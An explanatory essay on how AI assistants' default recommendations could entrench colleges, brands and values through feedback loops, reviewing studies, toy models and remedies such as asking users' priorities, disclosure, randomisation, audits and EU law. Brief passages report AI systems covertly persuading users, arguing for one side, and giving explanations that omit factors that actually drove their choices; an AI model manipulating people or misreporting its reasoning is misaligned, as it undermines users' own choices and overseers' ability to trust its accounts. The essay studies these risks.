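That model cannot easily separate the praise the college earned from the praise it didn't. Some of the praise may be deserved, since extra fees can pay for better teaching. In that case the next recommendation is sound, even though an earlier one caused the improvement. But a college can also become better known without becoming better. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to choose among ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One product had a well-known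 brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the known brand in all 670 trials. Rienecker and colleagues warn that outcomes like this could reinforce themselves by feeding back into training, but they did not measure whether that happens.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if it changes the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction helps cause the default.

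Suppose one group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the bank's lowest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise defaults by 0.2 points. The bank predicts 10%, charges interest to match, and sees 12% default. It retrains its model on the new records and predicts 12%, and defaults rise to 12.4%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 12.5%. Checking the model against the records would then show no error, even though the bank's own pricing causes a fifth of the defaults.

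Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it has helped to shape would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable point if small changes in the model cause small enough changes in the data, given some technical conditions on how the model measures error. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of defaults instead of 0.2, every round of retraining would push the prediction higher. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that keep learning as data arrive also converges to stability.

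A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one available, and even an accurate one may serve borrowers badly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, in which a model gets better at describing people, from steering, in which it moves people towards what it predicts. The theory fits assistants only loosely, because developers don't mainly train them to predict which college a student will pick. But an assistant could reach a similar stable point if it recommended college A because A was popular, and A stayed popular because the assistant recommended it.

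### A loop with two colleges

A small model shows when this could happen. College A has a share s of students' attention, and college B has the rest. The assistant recommends A with probability p:

p = s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k)

The number k sets how strongly the assistant favours the leader. If A has 60% of the attention and k is 1, the assistant recommends A 60% of the time. If k is 2, it recommends A 69% of the time. A fraction L of students follow the assistant, and the rest choose by their own taste, which favours A with probability T. A's share in the next period is:

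next s = (1 − L) × T + L × p

Suppose 55% of students would choose A on their own, half of all students follow the assistant, and k is 2. If A starts at 55%, its share rises to 57%, then 60%, and settles near 69%. The assistant enlarges A's majority but doesn't make it permanent, because A would reach 69% from any starting point and would fall to 31% if only 45% of students came to prefer it.

If tastes are evenly split and 80% of students follow the assistant, with k still at 2, the outcome depends on which college led at the start. If college A starts at 51%, its share climbs slowly at first, passes 80% after eight periods and ends near 89%. If it starts at 49%, its share ends near 11%.

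Near an even split, a one-point lead in attention becomes a lead of k points in recommendations, and a fraction L of that carries over into the next period. The lead therefore grows if L × k is more than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Here L × k is 1.6, so an accidental early lead determines the winner. An assistant that recommended colleges exactly in proportion to their popularity (k = 1) could delay a return to people's own tastes, but it couldn't prevent one unless everybody followed it.

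Once A has an 89% share, a change in tastes affects that share surprisingly little. The table shows A's final share if tastes move against it.

| Students who would choose A on their own | A's eventual share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 45% | 87% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 10% | 2% |

Even when only 20% of students would choose A independently, A still gets 78% of them. This entrenched lead collapses only when independent support falls below about 12%.

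This illustration is not a forecast, because nobody has measured k for a real assistant and an L of 0.8 is probably rare. The trial with data analysts implied an L of about 0.72, but its agent was arguing for a side. The model also leaves out factors other than popularity that might change an assistant's advice, such as fees or graduates' pay.

### Field data from college rankings

The longest real-world record of something like this loop again comes from U.S. News, which asks college presidents and deans to rate other colleges and counts their ratings towards its ranking. The magazine first ranked liberal arts colleges in 1983, using reputation alone, and Oberlin College came fifth. In 1988 it added measures of students and resources, and Oberlin dropped out of the top ten. Over the following years, Oberlin's reputation among other colleges' leaders drifted towards its new rank, although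 the college had changed little.

Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, tested whether this happened more widely. Among the top 25 liberal arts colleges and the top 25 universities of 1989, those with better ranks that year had better reputations in 2006, after adjusting for reputation in 1989 and later changes in quality. A rank one standard deviation better went with a later reputation 0.49 standard deviations better for liberal arts colleges and 0.22 for universities.

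Their adjustment accounts for how much a college's quality changed after 1989, but not for how good the college already was. If the ranking reflected strengths that presidents and deans were slow to notice, their opinions would have moved towards the rank even if they had never read it. Speaking for U.S. News, Morse defended the ratings on similar grounds, telling Inside Higher Ed that reputations are stable because colleges change slowly, and that the colleges with the best reputations also tend to have the best data.

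For a loop to exist, reputation must also influence later ranks. Reputation made up 25% of the score, so it should have had some influence, but reputation in 1989 did not predict rank in 2006 once Bastedo and Bowman controlled for rank in 1989. They took this as support for their view that ranks shape reputations and not the reverse, but it also suggests that little of the effect of ranks on reputation fed back into later ranks. With 50 institutions, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is consistent with the self-fulfilling prophecy in law schools, where applicants' responses carried only about a fifteenth of a change in rank into later ranks.

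The influence on reputation faded too. Ranks predicted later reputations from 1989 to 1995 and, less strongly, from 1995 to 2000, but ranks in 2000 did not predict reputations in 2006. Reputations may have caught up with the ranks by then, or other publishers' rankings may have diluted the magazine's influence.

### Experiments with songs and comments

Researchers can rerun a small market with and without information about what is popular, though they can't rerun Oberlin's history without U.S. News. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds",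 where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who saw no download counts, and a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity than when they scattered them over a grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The songs in between are the relevant comparison for a student choosing among many reasonable colleges.

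*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' download counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the overall ranking didn't come to match the inverted one.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the original data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. Listeners misled by a count could find out within minutes by playing the song. A student can't try out a college as easily, and if she never considers a neglected one, she won't find out what it offers.

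Online reviews and comments, which models may learn from, can also become less accurate guides to merit. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a website to start with an extra positive vote, an extra negative vote or neither. The extra positive vote attracted more positive votes, so undeserved praise grew. The extra negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds, which roughly cancelled out, and readers mostly corrected the undeserved criticism.

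People in these experiments were reacting to other people. No AI model learned from their choices and then advised the next group, so the experiments support only the human half of the feedback loop.

### Simulations of recommenders that retrain

Streaming services and online shops do retrain on choices that their own recommendations have influenced. To isolate what this does, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and a catalogue that gained ten items each round. They compared systems that trained once with systems that retrained every round. Their measure was how far the choices of similar users overlapped, beyond the overlap that perfect recommendations would produce. (People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.)

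Recommendation systems that trained only once made users' choices slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but the effect soon wore off. When systems retrained every round, this excess similarity kept growing without any matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who fared worst under the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had converged most. A system that ranked everything by popularity had the strongest effect on the population as a whole.

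Users' behaviour converged in this simulation even though their tastes never changed. Because tastes were fixed, the simulation cannot show whether people learn to like what a system offers. In a preliminary test, the researchers reweighted the training data to correct for the system's influence, which made users' behaviour less alike and left them better off.

The same loop would probably run more slowly for assistants. A streaming service can record every choice its users make, but a student's choice of college reaches a language model only if somebody writes about it and the developer then trains another model.

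### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a feedback loop between language models and their users can make both confident in a false belief, because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a student tells an assistant that she thinks college A is the best. The developer trains the model on conversations like hers, and the model later repeats her opinion to her. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes surer, and the next round of training picks up her greater confidence.

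In their mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each user gives the AI's view a certain weight relative to the user's own, and the AI gives each user's view a weight in the same way. The group settles on a false answer if:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

With 100 users, two weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. As with the condition L × k > 1 in the college example, a lead grows if each trip round the loop returns more than it started with. A billion users would not automatically cross the threshold, because the weight on each person's view tends to shrink as the group grows. The formula also assumes that the question has a correct answer, such as which college has the highest graduation rate. It therefore doesn't cover how much graduation rates should count against fees,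 which has no correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues then had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with different opinions on four topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them held similar views close to one extreme. This agreement is not very surprising, because the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no outside news that might have changed their minds.

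The researchers' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

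The downturns at version changes are the most interesting result, but they don't establish a loop. A new version may change what people ask about because it is better at certain tasks. A loop would require the new version to differ because it had learned from users influenced by an earlier version, and the WildChat data can't show that. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the downturns occurred. Their evidence also covers only the topics people raise, not which colleges or products they choose.

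### What weakens the loop

Fresh data on outcomes can correct an assistant that overrates a college. If the college's graduates struggle to find work, employment records will show it, however many people have praised the college online. The records only help if the assistant consults them. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, when given access to web search and asked for recommendations in 42 categories, such as banks and running shoes, answered every time without searching.

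Past recommendations can also affect outcome data, as they did with the bank's default records. If an assistant sends the strongest students to A, A's graduates will earn more even if its teaching is no better than B's. A later model that compared average salaries would then overrate A because of the earlier assistant's recommendations.

Rival assistants weaken the loop if they favor different options. In the example where A held 89%, suppose half of the assistant's followers moved to a rival that recommended each college equally often. Only 40% of students would still follow the original assistant, so L × k would fall to 0.8 and the split would drift back to 50:50.

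Studies have reached different conclusions about how much rival models differ. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine downloadable models about preferences in air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model answered consistently, but the models agreed little with one another, even on the most likely answers. Parikh tested 102 models, including those of every major developer, and found considerable agreement. When the models recommended brands in a category and then had to pick one, the most popular pick made up 60% to 69% of the answers on average. The difference may come from the task, because Huang and Diggans studied models as stand-ins for survey respondents rather than as advisers.

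When users state their priorities, the assistant stops relying on its default, at least for those priorities. In the shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a 10% price cut normally raised GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a product by about 18%. When the instructions said the customer was price-sensitive, the same cut raised the odds by 165%. The equivalent figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 20% and 81%. In the two-college example, students who get advice based on their own priorities no longer count towards L. With k at 2, history stops mattering once L falls below one half.

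Changing tastes counteract this feedback well when few people follow the assistant, but the table above shows that they may do little when most people do.

### Whether new models inherit old defaults

A college that benefits from one model's default may lose that benefit when the developer replaces the model. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash during the shopping experiments, the best-selling office lamp changed from Torchstar to Sunmory, and a Fitbit watch's share of sales fell by 25 percentage points. But Allouah and colleagues found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 when they repeated their tests on the same versions about two months apart. Changes therefore seem to come mostly in jumps, when a new version replaces an old one.

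Tests of other behaviour show similar jumps. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on benchmarks of trustworthiness and found that scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, almost as often down as up. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated experiments from 2024 with newer models from the same families and found that the models' relative trust in people and algorithms had changed noticeably. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, built from the same base but trained differently afterwards, preferred markedly different sources of news and other information.

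Some defaults last through many releases. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models released over five years. Oak made up 95% of the answers about trees, and Toyota made up 94% of the answers about car brands. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models increasingly gave the same answers as other models. Claude models did too, until the fifth generation reversed the trend.

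In Parikh's tests of recommendations, most models named Nike as a running-shoe brand but recommended Brooks when asked for advice, and named Google as a search engine but recommended DuckDuckGo. The recommended brand differed from the best-known one in 26 of the 42 categories, and it was usually a smaller brand with a specialist following. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the loop, in which an assistant favours whatever already sells most. If there is a loop in these markets, it would have to depend on what enthusiasts praise instead of what most people buy.

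The same study found a way for defaults to pass from one model to the next without first affecting the outside world. Parikh examined three open models at each stage of training. The shift towards the shared picks, which ranged from 11 to 24 percentage points, came mainly in preference training, where a model learns which of two answers is better. The training data hardly mentioned the brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers for one of the models, the brand that most models pick appeared in the better answer only three times.

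Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the AI models that developers use to decide which answers are better. In one case, preference training on answers rated by GPT-4o moved the new model's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o prefers. The estimate is uncertain (90% interval 2 to 14), and Parikh could only query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If this explanation is right, a new model can inherit an earlier model's brand preferences even if no customer ever followed the earlier model's advice.

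Frequent replacement of models therefore makes it harder for a preference for a particular lamp or watch to become entrenched, but it works less reliably against tastes that most models share. Even when a shared taste persists, earlier models may not have entrenched it, since two generations of models may both name oak because both learned from human writing in which oak is the typical tree. To show entrenchment, researchers would have to trace the later default to the earlier model's influence. The evidence on GPT-4o's ratings comes closest to doing that.

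### Entrenching a college or entrenching a value

An assistant could entrench college A without entrenching the idea that earnings matter most. Suppose a new college opens whose graduates earn more than A's. Students keep going to A if A itself is entrenched, but they move to the new college if the priority on earnings is entrenched instead. The cheap college near home stays empty in both cases.

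Real cases show that options and values can change separately. U.S. News overhauled its law school weights in 2023, and Yale and Stanford stayed at the top. The shopping agents did the reverse. Their favourite products differed from model to model, but Claude, GPT and Gemini all preferred cheaper, better-rated ones. (Most shoppers do too, so this is no sign of entrenchment.)

New data is also less useful for correcting an assistant's priorities than its factual errors. Salary records can show that an assistant has overestimated what A's graduates earn, but not that it gives earnings too much weight. People have to correct that by saying they want something else, and they may stop saying so if they have come to share the assistant's priorities.

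There is much less direct evidence for the larger claim that people come to share the model's priorities. Oberlin's decline is suggestive, because the magazine changed what counted as a good college and other colleges' leaders then lowered their opinion of Oberlin. They may have adopted the magazine's criteria or just remembered the rank. Qiu and colleagues found mixed results on moral and political topics. In the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, opinions on an economic policy hardly changed.

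People also learn what matters to them from sources that no assistant controls. Graduates may learn how much salary matters to them by paying rent in an expensive city, or how much closeness to home matters by moving far away. To compare an assistant's influence with that of such experiences, researchers would need to follow people for several years and record how they weigh pay against closeness to home, with some of them randomly assigned to an assistant that favors the opposite priority.

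## What could reduce the harm

An assistant applies its own priorities only where users haven't stated theirs, so the simplest remedy is for it to ask what matters to them before recommending anything. The assistant could also state its default priorities or vary its answers, and developers could change how they train and test the model. These remedies address different parts of the problem, and a remedy for one part can make another worse.

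### Asking what matters

An assistant can break a feedback loop by asking only some of its users about their priorities. In the earlier model where 80% of students followed the assistant, an accidental lead stops sustaining itself once fewer than half of all students get default advice, so the assistant would need to learn the real priorities of slightly more than three in eight of the students who follow it.

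Few people could say how much salary matters to them on a scale of 0 to 100, but most can compare two concrete options. Suppose each 0.1 on the earnings scale stands for $3,000 a year, so college A's graduates earn $9,000 a year more than college B's. The assistant can ask whether the student would give up $9,000 a year to pay lower fees and stay near home. Her answer settles the choice between these two colleges. To advise her on others, the assistant needs to know the most she would give up. If that is between nothing and $32,000, each well-chosen question halves the range, and five questions narrow it to a range of $1,000. Finding separate figures for fees and distance would take about ten questions, or more if she contradicts herself.

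An agent can save the user effort by relying on past choices instead of asking some of the questions. When Reusens and colleagues gave their hotel-booking models one or three of a user's earlier decisions, the models would generally pay more for extras if those decisions were expensive and less if they were cheap. But a past choice reflects the circumstances of the time. A traveller whose employer paid for her last three hotels may get expensive suggestions for a holiday she is paying for herself. An agent that keeps learning from its own picks can also narrow a person's range, as happened in the experiment with films and podcasts.

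### Turning a description into a choice

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can choose from a long list for someone who has described their priorities in ordinary language. The method, LISTEN, has two versions.

In LISTEN-U, the model reads the description and proposes an explicit weight for each numerical attribute, such as price or flight time. Ordinary software then scores every option and selects the top one. The model reviews that option in full, including details the formula ignores, and revises the weights if the option doesn't fit the description. In the main tests, this cycle ran 25 times.

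LISTEN-T uses a tournament instead of weights. The model picks the best option from each of 24 random batches of 32, then chooses among the winners.

The researchers tried both versions on two sets of flights, a catalogue of headphones and 4,938 possible university exam timetables. For each task, one person experienced in such decisions wrote down their priorities and ranked 11 to 16 of the most relevant options. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then made 40 attempts each to find an option the person had ranked highly.

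The tournament did reasonably well on every task. The weights worked best when a weighted score could represent what the person wanted. To test whether it could, the researchers drew 10,000 random weightings and counted how often the top option was on the person's list. It was for 34% of the weightings with one set of flights, but only 0.15% with the exam timetables. Strict requirements cause much of the difficulty. If a student insists on headphones with 30 hours of battery life, a weighted score may still favor a pair with 20 hours and good reviews. When the researchers replaced the strict requirements for headphones with softer preferences, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and LISTEN-U's choices improved considerably.

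Four other people also read each description and chose for its writer. Some of their picks were excellent, but many were not on the writer's list, and the models' picks were on it more consistently. Four people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that even a careful written description leaves much about the writer's preferences unclear.

Removing the description made Llama's tournament choices worse on all four tasks, as one would expect. More worryingly, it made no clear difference to Gemini's results in most settings. Jovine and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model built for efficiency, may make poor use of the extra text. The default may also have been good enough for some tasks, since most people like cheap, direct flights. In either case, developers can't assume a model that asks about priorities will act on the answers.

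The descriptions were also far more detailed than most requests. In one, headphones rated 4.8 by 20,000 people counted as better than headphones rated 4.9 by 1,000. Few people would type that much to buy a drill, so LISTEN helps more with using stated preferences than with eliciting them.

### When people don't know their priorities

An assistant's questions can influence a student's answers. If it mentions graduate pay first, she may treat pay as the natural starting point, much as the data analysts accepted their agent's way of measuring a farm's success. The wording of the options may also sway people, as it did the hotel models. The assistant could let the student say what she cares about before it suggests anything. Researchers could test whether this helps by asking different students the same questions in different orders.

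Letting people set their own weights doesn't guarantee that many will do so. Jeffrey Stake's website offered law school applicants a personal ranking, but U.S. News remained the dominant list. An assistant makes the task easier because it can ask about people's priorities in conversation. But some people delegate a choice because they don't want to think about it, and research on defaults suggests that many will skip the questions and accept the default.

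The assistant can spare users some effort by asking only when the answer could change its recommendation. If every division of the weight among the three college attributes were equally likely, college A would win in one seventh of cases. A question is therefore worthwhile, and B is the safer recommendation for a student who declines to answer. (Treating every division as equally likely is an assumption too, and splitting earnings into four measures would change the result.)

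### Showing the weighting

An assistant that has to guess a user's priorities can at least tell the user what it assumed. A student who sees that the advice rests on someone else's priorities then has a reason not to follow it.

With weights of 0.7 for earnings, 0.2 for affordability and 0.1 for closeness, college A leads college B by 0.73 to 0.66. If a tenth of the total weight moves from earnings to affordability, both colleges score 0.68, and any further move in that direction puts B ahead. As long as earnings keep a weight of 0.7, B never overtakes A, so a student who is sure of that weight doesn't need to worry about how to divide the rest between affordability and closeness.

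Most people would find dollars easier to judge than weights. At $3,000 for each 0.1, the default treats B's lower fees and shorter distance as worth $6,000 a year in salary. The assistant could tell the student in one sentence that it recommends A because A's graduates earn $9,000 more and it valued B's advantages at $6,000, but that she should choose B if those advantages are worth more than $9,000 to her. She would then have a specific figure to disagree with.

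The explanation also has to be true. The models that recommended family doctors explained every choice but almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity, although these had affected the results. Motger and colleagues similarly warn that a model's reasons may be rationalisations after the fact. One possible solution is the approach in LISTEN-U, where the model fixes the weights first and ordinary software does the scoring, so the stated weights are the ones that produced the answer. However, the formula handles strict requirements badly.

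Evidence from rankings gives little reason to expect that disclosing a model's priorities would change much by itself. U.S. News published its weights and printed a score beside each rank, yet patients and applicants still responded to the order. Telling users what would reverse the advice is more useful than giving them a table of weights, but researchers would have to compare the two in a trial to know whether people use that information. Disclosure also comes too late if a shopping agent gives its reasons only after buying.

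### Varying the answers

An assistant that knows nothing about a student could list both colleges and say whom each would suit. This takes little effort and leaves the choice with her. But the assistant still has to decide which options to list and in what order, and an agent told to buy one drill has to pick one.

The assistant could also vary its recommendation at random. In the two-college example, 400 of the 1,000 students are better suited to A and 600 to B. The table shows what would happen if they all followed the advice.

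| Recommendation to students who state no priorities | Students sent to A | Students sent to the wrong college |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1,000 | 600 |
| Always B | 0 | 400 |
| A or B with equal chance | 500 | 500 |
| A 40% of the time, B 60% | 400 | 480 |

Random advice misdirects fewer students than the bad default but more than the better one. In the last row, each college has as many students as it would have had without the assistant, but nearly half of the students are at the wrong college. Randomness can therefore protect colleges from a sudden shift in demand, but it does little for individual students, who would gain much more if the assistant asked them a question.

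Varying the recommendations helps students much more when places are limited. In the example of 1,000 applicants and 20 programmes with 50 places each, only 250 applicants got their first choice when the assistant recommended the same five programmes to everyone. If it instead picked one of the 20 at random for each applicant, without trying to balance the numbers, about 945 would get their first choice. The five slightly better programmes would still be full or nearly full, so few of the better places would be wasted. There is no such benefit with drills, because everyone could have had the better drill.

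### The case for a lottery

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires an element of chance when software decides who gets a job, a medical treatment or a welfare benefit. The paper draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires someone to get a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. Broome thinks it implausible that a patient should lose that chance altogether because her claim is very slightly weaker. He therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

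Jain and colleagues add that software can rarely measure precisely how strong people's claims are. A small gap between two people's scores may only reflect which records the developer happened to use for training.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce terrible results. A patient who would lose a finger without a medicine could win it over a patient who would die without it. Jain and colleagues accept that very strong and very weak claims shouldn't go into a lottery, and propose a partial one. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, for example, the top 125 would get places automatically. The next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the remaining 125 places, and the other 625 would get nothing.

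In one set of simulations, a partial lottery of this kind reduced the expected quality of the people selected by about 2%. With three or more decision-makers, it cut systemic rejection by over 20%. Another simulation used Swiss records from 2003 to choose unemployed people for extra help. Of the quarter with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, about 63% did become long-term unemployed, compared with 44% of the whole group. Using a partial lottery lowered that 63% by less than one percentage point. Selecting strictly by predicted risk was already wrong about more than a third of the people chosen, which supports the argument that its fine distinctions weren't worth much.

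The researchers also tried a lottery based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the data and gave places to people whom all 11 selected. They filled the remaining places by a draw among everyone else, with better odds for people whom more models selected. For one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the draw and reduced performance by only 0.2 percentage points. An assistant could find near-ties in a similar way, by checking whether small changes in its instructions or data change its top choice.

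Hedden and Raghavan are less convinced by the argument from fairness. They note that Broome offers no real argument for giving people with weaker claims a chance, and suggest that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim.

Advice raises a further objection, because the user has asked for what is best for her. An assistant that recommends a worse college to reduce competition for others is no longer working for her. This objection is decisive when products are plentiful, unless the assistant can't tell which option is better. It is weaker when places are limited, because an applicant who gets the same recommendation as everyone else may have a 25% chance of admission. Telling her that several programmes are nearly tied, and that the assistant picked one at random to avoid crowding, would be honest and probably good advice.

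Varied recommendations also generate evidence about neglected options. Hedden and Raghavan describe a standard method, the upper confidence bound, that ranks options by how good they could plausibly be, so an unfamiliar brand ranks higher because little is known about it. They cite a study of hiring data from a large American company in which this method selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that ranked candidates by estimated quality. They doubt that it would suit an assistant whose users each want the best option today. But they note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show some results the companies expect to be worse, to learn how people respond, and that competition hasn't forced them to stop.

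The randomness that assistants already have is a poor substitute, since it left the same five brands in every drill list.

### Using several models

People could also get some variety by consulting several assistants, though less than they might expect, because models from different companies favour many of the same options and make many of the same mistakes. Regulators who count vendors may therefore overestimate how many independent judgements the public is getting.

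Combining several models into one can improve accuracy about facts, such as what graduates earn, but it doesn't restore variety in priorities. Averaging the two weightings in the college example gives 0.55 for earnings, 0.25 for affordability and 0.2 for closeness. College B then scores 0.69 and College A scores 0.635, so the combined model recommends B to all 1,000 students. That is better than recommending A to everyone, but 400 students still get the wrong college.

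### Training for more than one set of priorities

Developers can try to build this variety into the model itself. In a 2024 paper that named the field of pluralistic alignment, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so it would explain the case for both colleges. A steerable model can adopt particular priorities on request, so it would recommend B to a student who put cost first. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does, so it would recommend A 40% of the time and B 60%.

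Steerability matters most for advice, because it alone gets the right college to each student who states her priorities. The distributional aim matches the last row of the table, where demand stays the same but 480 students get the wrong college. That aim suits a model that stands in for survey respondents better than one that advises a person. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard alignment training may make a model's answers less like the spread of views in a population. This fits the later finding that preference training pushed models towards the same brands, and it suggests that developers could help by using a wider range of raters at that stage.

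### What developers say they want

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. An assistant is in that situation when its user hasn't stated any priorities. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the revised document's five values, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

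In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to defaults, where OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. For the student choosing a college, this favours asking her or showing her the weighting over silently applying one. It doesn't settle what to do if she insists on a single recommendation. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

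OpenAI also limits how far a model may act for society's benefit. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A model that decided by itself to steer students away from crowded programmes for the common good would be hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI could openly adopt such a policy, or the model could suggest a less crowded programme to improve the student's own chances.

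Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a similar combination of aims. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with and to society, to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, and to be careful about promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. Of the two companies' aims, Anthropic's come closer to the concern about shared defaults. But a model that promotes no opinions can still recommend the same five brands of drill to everyone.

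These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the Spec, which the company released with prompts for checking how well models follow it. In another test, OpenAI had a model rank answers by how well they fitted the Spec, and people agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political and sexual content. Anthropic evaluates how far Claude's behaviour departs from its constitution, according to third-party notes on *Claude's Constitution*. A model could do well on all of these tests while giving earnings a weight of 0.7 for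 every silent student, because the tests compare answers with written principles, not with what each student wanted.

Written policies can correct a default faster than any other remedy. U.S. News, for example, changed its law school weights in a single year. But they also let one company make the decision. If a developer instructed its model to put cost first, 400 of the 1,000 students would still get the wrong college, now because the company deliberately chose that priority.

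### Public tests of defaults

Outsiders could measure the defaults of each new model and publish the results. The method already exists. Reusens and colleagues used 240 pairs of hotel rooms to estimate the price each model's choices implied for a harbour view, and a program can collect that many answers in an afternoon. A useful audit would repeat the same test with every release and report what the model recommends to someone who states no priorities, how far the recommendation moves when the person states some, and how often the model asks about them.

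Auditors should test the choices assistants make instead of relying on the assistants' explanations, and they should test the apps people use as well as the programming interface. Motger and colleagues note that earlier attempts to audit app stores ran into trouble because the stores revealed little and their interfaces kept changing. Audits of assistants face the same two problems.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm than when they result from many different ones. When a developer corrects a skewed default, the change applies to everyone at once.

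An audit that reported a weight of 0.7 on earnings would give colleges a target, as the U.S. News formula did for law schools. Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing only broad trade-offs and keeping their exact test questions private.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain those systems' main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering results, users must be able to switch between them easily. The largest platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

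These rules do not fit assistants well. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, but an assistant writes an answer for one person. An assistant that searches the web looks more like a search engine. The clearest case is an AI answer built into Google Search or Microsoft's Bing, both of which the Commission designated in 2023. A designation that covered only an assistant's search function might not apply to answers that come entirely from training, so the legal duties for the same question could depend on whether the model searched. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 42 of Parikh's requests for recommendations without searching.

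Competition rules in the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibit designated "gatekeeper" companies from ranking their own products and services above those of rivals, and virtual assistants are among the services the Commission can designate. Such a rule could stop an assistant from favouring its developer's own hotel-booking service, but it wouldn't prevent a preference for expensive drills or American universities if the developer has no stake in them.

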